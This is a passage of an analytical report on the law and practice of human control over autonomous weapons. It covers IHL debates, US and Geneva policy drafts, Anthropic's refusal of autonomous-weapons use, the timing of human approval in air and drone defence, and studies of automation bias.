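This creates a dilemma for the ICRC. If only people may make the legal assessments, and some of those assessments are impossible until the weapon has selected a target, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most governments do. The alternative, which Sari prefers, is to let machines carry out part of the assessment. Sari argues that the Protocol places the duty on people but does not restrict the means they use to fulfil it. A machine could even apply the rule that an attacker must presume civilian status when in doubt, by holding fire whenever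 its confidence in a match fell below the level that a reasonable commander would accept.

The officer can sometimes avoid this dilemma, because a person can know something about every possible target without knowing which one the weapon will strike. If the officer has good evidence that there are no civilians or civilian objects anywhere in the search area, they can judge at noon that no strike there will cause excessive civilian harm. This is why the ICRC insists that such weapons be used only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

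Verification is harder to settle in advance. The officer can know how often the Harpy mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, but cannot check the particular radar it will find. The ICRC partly answers this by letting machines carry out technical tasks as long as people judge whether those tasks are done well enough for the attack to be lawful. Sari replies that comparing a signal with a library is already part of legal verification, because the work mixes fact and law. Both would allow a strike on a military radar in an empty desert, and would disagree mainly about what to call the machine's contribution.

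The disagreement has practical consequences when civilians may be nearby. Sari imagines a weapon based on the SPICE-250, a guided munition that recognises targets with a camera. It would search an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, rank what it finds and choose a target. It would identify these vehicles by visual features it has learned to associate with them, whereas the Harpy detects the radar signal that makes its target hostile. The imagined weapon's reliability would therefore depend on how well those visual features match the ones that matter in law.

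Someone or something must also assess proportionality after this weapon has chosen a target. Sari sees three possibilities. The weapon could send its information to a person, which would almost certainly slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, which nearly everyone agrees current AI cannot do. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected a risk to civilians, which would make the assessment unnecessary but severely limit the weapon's usefulness. Avoiding all damage to civilian property may also be much harder than avoiding harm to people.

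Sari argues that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so they must involve people if people can verify it with more confidence than a machine can, other things being equal. They need not do so if the military disadvantage of human checking would far outweigh the protection it could add, for instance because the advantage of attacking would disappear during the delay. The machine must also be able to verify targets well enough by itself.

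This seems the best account of the existing law because it fits the wording of Article 57 and explains why a gun may fire automatically at a rocket that will land in seconds, while a drone that has been watching a parked lorry for an hour should wait for a person's approval. But it is easy to abuse, since an army that wants speed can describe almost any delay as a lost advantage, and outsiders will seldom be able to check.

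### The duty to call off an attack

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once "it becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. Facts can become apparent only to someone who has the means to notice them, so one could argue that the duty never arises if nobody is watching.

Under that reading, an attacker would benefit from not looking, and it conflicts with the duty to keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible. According to Sari, the national manuals of Denmark and Norway also require more than a place on an approved target list. Commanders must have current intelligence and keep reassessing the target until the attack.

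A weapon can be lawful, however, even if nobody can stop it after launch. Artillery is lawful, though nobody can recall a shell. The Harpy differs from a shell mainly in how long it stays in the air. A shell usually lands soon after the crew fires it, so the facts have little time to change, whereas Sari cites a report that the Harpy can search for two and a half hours. A column of refugees could walk into the area in that time. What the officer knew at noon becomes less reliable the longer the munition stays in the air.

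Machines can cancel attacks in some circumstances. The Harpy's manufacturer says the munition aborts its attack if the target radar stops transmitting before impact. But a family sheltering beside the radar would not change its signal, so the munition would continue its dive. An automatic abort responds only to changes that its designers anticipated and the munition's sensors can detect.

The ICRC concludes that designers should let users monitor autonomous weapons and switch them off in time. But it would accept a weapon that nobody can stop if the weapon destroys or neutralises itself, and has a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. A 1907 convention on naval mines set a precedent by requiring certain mines to become harmless when those who laid them lost control.

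The duty to cancel therefore supports having a human on the loop wherever that is feasible, most strongly for weapons that search for a long time or over a wide area. It does not require a human in the loop, whose approval the weapon would need before striking. With a human on the loop, the strike goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. This veto is of little use if the supervisor cannot see the target or has no time to act, but how well it works in practice is a separate question from whether the law calls for it.

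### What the United States requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a weaker requirement than a human in the loop. If a commander has judged the situation beforehand, the appropriate level at the moment of firing may be none. The directive's latest revision, from January 2023, was still the basis of American policy in June 2026, when a Senate committee proposed writing much of it into law.

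The committee's text is in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it keeps the phrase about appropriate judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added to the bill so that people would keep authority over lethal force.

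The draft also tries to give the old phrase some content. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

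These requirements would put a human on the loop, but a weapon could meet all of them and still fire without human approval. None of them guarantees the operator enough time to intervene. The draft's only absolute rule would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Elsewhere the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

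The records may be the most useful part. The committee also wants a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show whether supervisors ever stop anything. But the systems need testing first, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the proposed funding of the office responsible by two-thirds.

Congress had not enacted any of this by early December. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill. The House of Representatives released a version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Congress is promoting autonomy as well as regulating it. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year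 2027* (2026) has sections on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, and on operational autonomy for unmanned ships.

### The talks in Geneva

The main international negotiations take place in Geneva, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The chair revises a draft, called the rolling text, as the talks go on. Sari analyses the version of 5 June 2026.

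Under the June text, states "must only" use autonomous weapons in accordance with humanitarian law, whereas an earlier draft had "may only". The text treats human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law, but adds that this does not mean constant, direct control. The appropriate degree of control depends on the weapon and the situation. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

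One paragraph comes closer to the ICRC's position by requiring a responsible chain of command, including "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari finds that this phrase could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment but need not carry out every part of it, or that a person must make the assessment and never leave it to a machine. The chair's commentary does not resolve the ambiguity. Several delegations have objected that the whole idea of context-appropriate human judgement and control is too vague and does not clearly reflect existing law.

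Neither meaning would require a person to approve every strike. Even if only a person may assess whether an attack is lawful, by the ICRC's argument that person could do so when activating the weapon.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more than the wording on judgement, because it determines which weapons the rules cover. The June draft covers a system only if it can "identify, select, and engage a target", all without an operator's help. The draft excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

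Suppose software finds fifty vehicles, ranks them and proposes an attack on each, and an officer approves all fifty in two minutes. If the officer's approval counts as selecting the targets, the system is not an autonomous weapon and the draft's rules do not apply to it, even though the approval was hurried and added almost nothing to the decision.

Some delegations have argued for a broader definition to close such loopholes. Others fear that it would cover weapons already in lawful use, such as missiles that guide themselves after launch. Their concern is reasonable, but the definition need not depend on whether a person clicks a button. Sari would define selection to include finding and identifying a target as well as making the final choice. Regulators would then have to ask which of these tasks the person performed.

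Governments have also disagreed for years about whether any rules they agree on should be binding. In 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a framework that could lead to a legally binding instrument. In 2022 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a paper of "principles and good practices". The UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states on such matters, affirmed in 2023 and 2024 that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

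In November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to develop an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. States that want a treaty therefore secured a drafting process without the states that oppose one having to accept a binding instrument.

### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 a similar dispute arose between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that current AI was not reliable enough to select and strike targets without people, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

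Under the law as described above, Anthropic was asking for more than the law requires. The Pentagon could lawfully use some fully autonomous weapons, at least against military objects in places without civilians. But Anthropic's argument about the technology's capability was reasonable, and a supplier that doubts its product is safe for a particular use has good reason to say so.

Critics objected that the company had treated human approval as the safeguard. Its refusal covered weapons that act without a person, but not software that proposes targets for a person to approve. It would not cover the officer who approves fifty vehicles in two minutes, and the Geneva definition might not either.

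The objection is strong because Amodei's reason for the refusal applies to both kinds of system. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, adding a person helps only if that person can catch its mistakes. Anthropic's line still has some value, because it is fairly easy to check and keeps someone in a position to refuse. But that person also needs enough time and information to know when to refuse, and a contract that requires only their approval provides neither.

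## How much time human approval takes, and what the delay costs

A person who approves a use of force needs enough time to notice if something is wrong with it. Staff planning an attack on a bridge may have weeks, but a ship's crew may have only seconds before a missile hits. If approval takes longer than the time available, requiring it means nobody acts in time.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a rocket launcher, and an operator in another country must approve the strike. A person or software has to detect the launcher and identify it, and the picture has to reach the operator's screen. The operator then has to understand it, judge whether the strike would be lawful and, in some cases, get a commander's permission. The order then has to travel back to the drone, and the missile has to fly to the target.

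Human approval accounts for only part of this delay, because a machine that fires by itself must also detect and identify its target. Against small drones, detection is often the hardest step, according to *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Radars that guide weapons detect small drones only at short range, and clutter causes false alarms. Good defences therefore combine sensors. A microphone or radio receiver might pick up something suspicious, and a camera or a more precise radar then checks what it is.

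Sending signals between the weapon and the person approving its use usually adds little delay. A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to arrive, so sending the picture and returning the order takes about half a second, plus processing time. That delay hardly matters when the target is a parked launcher, but it can be too long to stop a missile that is about to hit.

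Understanding and legal judgement usually take longer. An operator may need only a glance to assess an enemy rocket over a desert, but might have to watch a truck for an hour to find out whether an army is using it. A good display can save time, for instance by marking the apartment block behind the target.

Getting permission can take the longest. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) explain that ministers and senior officials decide on some very sensitive targets themselves. They grew used to being closely involved during the slower campaigns of the past two decades. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, most of these decisions would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. That would save a great deal of time and still leave a person, though a less senior one, in charge of each strike.

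### Days, minutes and seconds

Planned strikes usually leave plenty of time for human approval. Tollast and colleagues write that staff often identify and locate such targets days or weeks in advance. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes planners issuing guidance between 24 hours and 10 days before a mission. An extra hour of legal review lengthens a three-day planning process by about 1.4 per cent. The doctrine also requires staff to keep checking that the target is lawful until the strike takes place, so some of the work must be done at the end even when planning starts early.

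Forces have only minutes to strike a fleeting target, such as a launcher about to drive away. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes an attack on Taliban troops and tanks on a ridge in Afghanistan. An American controller on the ground measured their position with a laser and sent it to the command centre, which passed it to a B-52 bomber. The bombs hit 19 minutes after the process began, which was quicker because the target was in plain view. A year later, according to the same magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003), the Air Force wanted to hit fleeting targets in under 10 minutes.

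Thirty seconds of careful checking would be 5 per cent of 10 minutes and less than 3 per cent of 19 minutes. An officer who is ready, informed and authorised to decide therefore adds little delay. If the request has to pass through three headquarters, the launcher may well be gone before the answer arrives.

Missile defence leaves only seconds for human approval. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the naval gun's range as "just a couple of miles" and notes that some anti-ship missiles fly at half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds.

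Interceptor missiles reach further, but they take time to get there. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the Sea Sparrow, a ship's defensive missile, a flight time of 6 seconds to a target 1.5 kilometres away. An attacking missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover 1.8 kilometres in that time, so to intercept it at 1.5 kilometres, the ship must fire when the missile is 3.3 kilometres away. A human must therefore approve the shot at least 11 seconds before the missile would hit.

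### Eight drones and one operator

Attacks by small drones fall between these cases. *Countering the Swarm* estimates that defenders usually make all their decisions about a drone "in a matter of minutes". An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a group of drones can use up that time.

In this example, eight drones fly straight towards a base at 35 metres a second (126 kilometres an hour) and arrive together. Sensors detect them all 2 kilometres away, so they will arrive in 2,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 57 seconds. One operator starts work at once and judges them one at a time. For now, we also assume that the base can destroy each drone as soon as the operator approves.

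If each judgement takes 15 seconds, the operator approves the third shot after 45 seconds and would approve the fourth after 60, three seconds too late, so five drones get through. The third approval comes with 12 seconds to spare, so if the drones take longer than that to appear on the screen, the operator has time for just two approvals.

At 2 seconds each, the operator approves all eight in 16 seconds. But 2 seconds is only about long enough to see a marker and press a button, so the operator would have little chance of noticing that one of the eight was a light aircraft.

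| What changes | Time available | Time per judgement | Drones approved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one careful operator | 57 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 |
| The operator hurries | 57 seconds | 2 seconds | 8 |
| A second operator helps | 57 seconds | 15 seconds | 6 |
| Three operators share the work | 57 seconds | 15 seconds | 8 |
| Sensors detect the drones at 4.2 kilometres | 120 seconds | 15 seconds | 8 |
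| One approval covers the whole group | 57 seconds | 15 seconds for all eight | 8 |

More operators help only if they divide the drones between them, since two people studying the same drone save no time. Better sensors help without extra staff, because each additional kilometre of warning gives the operator about 29 seconds, almost enough for two more judgements.

Group approval is the easiest change, and it makes sense when the drones fly in formation from enemy territory. But one of them might be a friendly surveillance drone on its way home. *Countering the Swarm* notes that friendly and hostile drones can be particularly hard to tell apart when both sides fly the same commercial models, as in Ukraine. Software could reduce this risk by flagging any object whose speed or course differs from the rest. If it flagged two, the operator could spend 15 seconds on the group and 15 on each of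 those two, for a total of 45 seconds. Commanders can also give approval before a raid begins, though they then know less about what will arrive.

The example has so far ignored the time the gun needs. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Sampson, 2026) gives the manufacturer's figure for the range of the Marine Corps's new Bullfrog gun, which is nearly half a mile, or about 800 metres. Drones flying at 35 metres a second cross that distance in 23 seconds. If a gun with this range needs 5 seconds to aim at each drone, shoot it down and confirm the hit, it can destroy only four of the eight, even without human approval. One careful operator approves three in time, so the approval delay lets one extra drone through, not five as it did when the gun's time was ignored. With a second operator, four approvals would be ready before the drones came into range, and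 the delay would let no extra drones through.

### Counting the people behind the delay

The delay puts people at the base at greater risk. Suppose each drone that gets through has a one in four chance of killing someone. If approval is the only limit, the careful operator lets through five drones that a fully automatic defence would have stopped, which adds an expected 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 deaths per raid. If the gun is limited to four drones anyway, the careful operator lets through only one more than the automatic defence would, which adds an expected 0.25 deaths.

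The lives lost because an operator takes care must be weighed against those of the people an automatic gun would kill by mistake. Suppose a light aircraft with two people aboard sometimes strays into a raid, and a careful operator would always spare it but the machine would shoot it down. If care leads to 1.25 additional deaths per raid, it saves lives overall only if an aircraft appears in more than five raids out of eight. If care leads to 0.25 additional deaths per raid, the break-even point is one raid in eight.

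Over a battlefield with no civilian flights, both rates are implausibly high, and requiring a separate approval for each drone would probably lead to more deaths. Near a busy airfield, the second rate might be possible. With a second operator, the approval causes no deaths on these assumptions, so any aircraft it saves is a net gain. The harm from requiring approval therefore depends partly on how many operators a government is willing to pay for.

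The calculation leaves out operators' mistakes, and it counts every death equally, although many people think it worse to kill an innocent pilot than to fail to stop an enemy drone. It also leaves out shelter, although *Countering the Swarm* recommends that troops take cover while the defences work. Sounding an alarm needs no legal judgement, so a machine can do it at once and give people at the base the full 57 seconds to reach a bunker. If that halves the chance that a drone kills somebody, it also halves the expected number of deaths from the operator's delay.

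### How close-in weapons divide the work

In the fastest defences, the human decision comes before the attack. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the US Navy's last-ditch guns and missiles exist to respond automatically, faster than people can react. In the Phalanx gun's manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer also chooses the target, fires and determines whether the target has been destroyed. GulfLINK, a US military website about the 1991 Gulf War, also lists ceasing fire among the automatic functions.

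The crew still makes decisions, such as when to switch to automatic mode and back. They can take minutes over these and consider whether friendly aircraft or civilian ships are nearby. Once a fast missile is within range, they can do very little. The Sea Sparrow's fire control is similarly automatic, with a crew present only to intervene.

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles leave even less time. A typical system uses radar to detect an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit the vehicle, and destroys it or knocks it off course a short distance away. A rocket fired from 100 metres away and flying at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. Nobody could look at a picture and make a legal judgement in that time. The important judgement is whether to have the system on while friendly soldiers or civilians are walking beside the vehicle, since fragments from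 the interception could hit them.

Counter-drone guns have more time than either. The Bullfrog tracks and aims automatically, which spares the operator the hardest physical task, hitting a small moving drone by hand. A single drone takes 23 seconds to cross the gun's range at the speed used above, so an operator could spend 15 seconds on the judgement and still leave the gun 8 seconds to hit it. Requiring approval is therefore practical against one drone, but it may not be against eight.

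TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) points out that the Bullfrog, though marketed as an anti-drone weapon, has other uses. The argument from speed does not automatically apply when the targets are people. A person running towards the gun at 5 metres a second would need almost three minutes to cover 800 metres. Someone with a rifle could be dangerous much sooner, but the operator would also have much more to judge than with a drone, including whether the person was a civilian or trying to surrender.

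American policy makes a similar distinction. The U.S. Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Its Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as an operator supervises them and they select only *materiel* targets, meaning objects and not people. The exemption fits the limits of human approval fairly well, because these attacks may come too fast, or involve too many targets, for a person to approve each shot. Guns that defend against a lone, slow drone could also qualify, although a person may have time to approve each shot.

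### When the link fails

If an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely operated weapon, human approval cannot reach it while the jamming lasts. A drone that must wait for permission will circle until it runs low on fuel, or return to base. Horowitz, in War on the Rocks, cites this risk in arguing for autonomous weapons, since American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

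The strength of the argument depends on what the weapon is for. If a drone loses contact with its operator on the way to attack a bridge, the army can usually try again the next day. If it loses contact while protecting a convoy from other drones, people may die. An enemy who knows that a weapon always needs approval can stop it from firing by jamming its link to the operator.

Letting the weapon act alone whenever the link fails has the opposite weakness, because the enemy could remove human control by jamming the link, and could do so when civilians or decoys were in front of the weapon. The version of Directive 3000.09 that the Department of Defense replaced in 2023 had a sensible compromise for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and vehicles. If communications failed, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone on its way to a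 particular launcher could therefore finish its attack, but could not look for a new target.

But under that compromise, the operator can no longer call off the attack if the launcher moves beside a clinic. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within its intended time and area, the directive's current version requires it to break off the attack or get more input from an operator. With the link down, it can only break off the attack.

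Commanders can avoid much of the problem by putting the operator closer to the weapon. A soldier connected to a gun by a cable can still approve its shots when the radio is useless. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* notes that if poor communications prevent ministers and generals from overseeing strikes, commanders in the field have to decide instead. Losing contact with headquarters is therefore a reason to let a junior officer decide, and there is reason to consider letting the machine decide only when it has lost contact with everyone.

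### Whether the faster side wins

Many people who work on targeting think legal checks are a luxury in a serious war. Tollast and colleagues often heard the claim that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by such rules, so slowing down to follow them is an unacceptable risk. Taken further, the argument is that an army that lets its machines fire without approval will beat one that requires it.

The argument is right about short defensive engagements. A ship that cannot fire at a missile within a few seconds will be hit. Saturation attacks create the same problem at slower speeds, since an attacker can always send more drones than the operators can judge. Automation is also least likely to mistake a civilian for a target in these conditions. Ramos, who opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in well-ordered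 airspace.

The case for removing human approval is much weaker for attacks on ground targets, where other things often take longer than approval. An enemy can send out false radio signals, so staff may need a drone or satellite to confirm what is really there, and several headquarters may want the same one. Munitions also run out. Removing human approval would not give NATO more missiles or satellites. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), finds that the alliance cannot handle large volumes of data fast enough and lacks the capacity to attack hundreds of targets a day.

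Paperwork can cause longer delays than an operator's approval. A base that waits three months for permission to use a jammer loses far more protection than it would if an operator took 15 seconds to approve each shot. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up counter-drone defences at American bases and other domestic sites. Its targets include safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Officials must now treat delay in handling these requests as an operational risk, and the Pentagon wants to cut one kind of software approval from months to days or weeks. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

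Approval could become the bottleneck as the rest of targeting gets faster. JAPCC's article predicts that digital systems and AI could increase NATO's targeting capacity more than tenfold without more human staff. One European general has spoken of identifying 3,000 targets a day. If each target needed five minutes of review, that would take 250 hours a day, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, it would take 188 people. An army that can supply weapons for 3,000 strikes a day can provide either number of reviewers, as long as the reviews can wait. When a target is about to disappear, a large staff helps only if a reviewer is free immediately.

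The British project to link sensors and weapons has adopted the principle that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards inherently add steps and take time. They are right about a single strike, but over a campaign, a check that stops an army from wasting a missile on a decoy saves the time and money needed to replace the missile. These savings can sometimes make up for the delay.

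Speed does not guarantee victory either. The same authors describe the recent American and Israeli campaigns in Iran and Gaza as historic in speed and scale, but do not yet consider either a strategic victory. They also warn that fast, decentralised targeting can wear an enemy down without defeating it. There is some evidence that units in Ukraine have used scarce reconnaissance to hunt drone crews when striking supply depots might have achieved more. A commander who takes time to choose between such targets can do better than one who attacks whatever the sensors find first.

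### When both sides are fast

Speed creates a further danger when each side's weapons respond to the other's. Suppose two hostile navies are in a narrow strait, each with an automatic system that fires at the source of any attack within 2 seconds. A fault makes one ship fire a missile. The other side's system fires back, the first responds to that, and within a minute the two have exchanged about 30 shots. An admiral who needed one minute to understand that the first shot was a mistake would be too late to prevent this exchange.

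If either navy required a person to approve its return fire, and that person took a minute, the exchange would pause after one or two shots, depending on which navy required approval. A delay on one side is enough because each system responds to the other. The navy that waits risks being fired on again, but the pause gives both sides time to find out that the first shot was a mistake.

This danger applies mainly to weapons that strike back. If it identifies its targets correctly, a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles harms nobody on the other side and gives the enemy little new reason to escalate. It may even calm a crisis, because leaders whose ships have survived are under less pressure to retaliate. A navy can therefore consistently let a ship's defensive guns fire automatically while requiring human approval before the ship attacks the launcher.

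The case for runaway escalation rests more on reasoning than on evidence. There is no well-known case of two automated forces starting a war by accident, and people have started many wars without automation. Tollast and colleagues discuss escalation caused by people. They expect that junior commanders with more freedom to strike will sometimes provoke a stronger enemy response, intentionally or not. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, adds that mistakes can spread faster when targeting is faster.

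Slow approval can also make a crisis worse. A government that fears losing its missiles before anyone can authorise their use may fire them first, or delegate the decision to junior officers or machines. Protecting the missiles in hardened shelters or on submarines would reduce that fear and give leaders more time to find out whether an attack was real.

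## How well people judge when they have seconds

The example of the eight drones assumed that an operator who spent 15 seconds on each one would notice a light aircraft, and that one who spent 2 seconds probably would not. Researchers have tested such assumptions, first in aviation, later in medicine and other fields, and recently with military cadets. They look for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Air defence crews have made fatal mistakes of both kinds.

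### Two air defence crews

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as algorithm aversion. They say that the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement. "Aversion" may be too strong, since people who misread a display have not knowingly rejected it, but the crew did not use the better information that the system provided.

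The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Rereading an altitude takes a few seconds, so there was time to catch that mistake.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake. They shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew, and an American Hornet, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe both human and machine failures. The automated tracking and identification systems made errors, and the army's established practice was to leave the weapon on its automatic settings. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed what they saw on the screen.

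Training operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot crews even less likely to question their system. Operators need a way to tell, in the time they have, whether the machine is right in a particular case.

### Following a robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants play the part of a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember, with no time limit, which symbol it had carried.

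After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

| | First experiment (135 people, laboratory) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
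| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random guessing would have given 50 per cent. The robot's human-like manner explains little of the effect, because people still changed their judgements 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine showed its assessment in a text box.

Deferring was more reasonable than these figures suggest. In the first experiment, participants who changed their first answer had been about 49 per cent confident in it, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. In the second, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who half remembers a picture and thinks a partner remembers it better has good reason to defer. Their mistake was to think the robot was competent. They received no feedback that could have corrected this, though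 the robot's disagreeing with them half the time might have made them suspicious.

Extra time would not have helped the participants much, since they already had as much as they wanted and the symbol was no longer there to recheck. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often an officer would give way, but it shows how little a person's second opinion is worth when that person cannot check the first.

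### Wings, tails and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their answer, and changed it 23 per cent of the time.

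A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are modest. People also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid the aircraft better, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

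In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those trials include many in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

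This result is encouraging for anyone who wants officers to review a machine's advice, but it does not prove that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They also got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The difference between the groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

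Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained as when it was described as still being tested. The young people in the public sample responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure probably exaggerates how much the participants distrusted the AI. For cadets, it represents 229 rejections in 516 trials, but 516 matches the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, and about half of that advice would have been correct. Cadets would then have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, most of them had already given the right answer and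 had nothing to change.

The cadets resisted wrong advice far better than the participants in the robot experiments. The figures are not fully comparable, because the robot experiments counted only cases where the advice contradicted the participant's answer, whereas some of the wrong advice to cadets matched a wrong answer they had already given. But this difference explains only part of the gap. A likely reason for much of the rest is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. So 7 to 10 seconds can be enough for a simple visual check.

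The cadets had to recognise an aircraft's tail, but not to consider who was aboard or what lay beneath the aircraft, as someone approving a strike must. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice a danger the machine has failed to flag. An officer reviewing a proposed strike may have to notice such a danger, for instance if the software has not marked a clinic next to the target.

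### What hurry does to experts

Pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease, routinely work under time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first on their own, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

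The AI made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of cases they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because experts in a hurry moved further towards the AI's estimate. It did not make these errors more common, though with only 28 participants the experiment could easily have missed a small rise.

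*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* compares how people match faces with the help of recognition software under three levels of time pressure. People relied on the software more when they were hurried. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the software alone was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected hurried people to gain more from its correct answers and to accept more of its wrong ones.

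Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely less. The effect probably depends on the task, especially on how long it takes to check the machine's answer. For example, a ten-second limit does little harm if checking takes two seconds.

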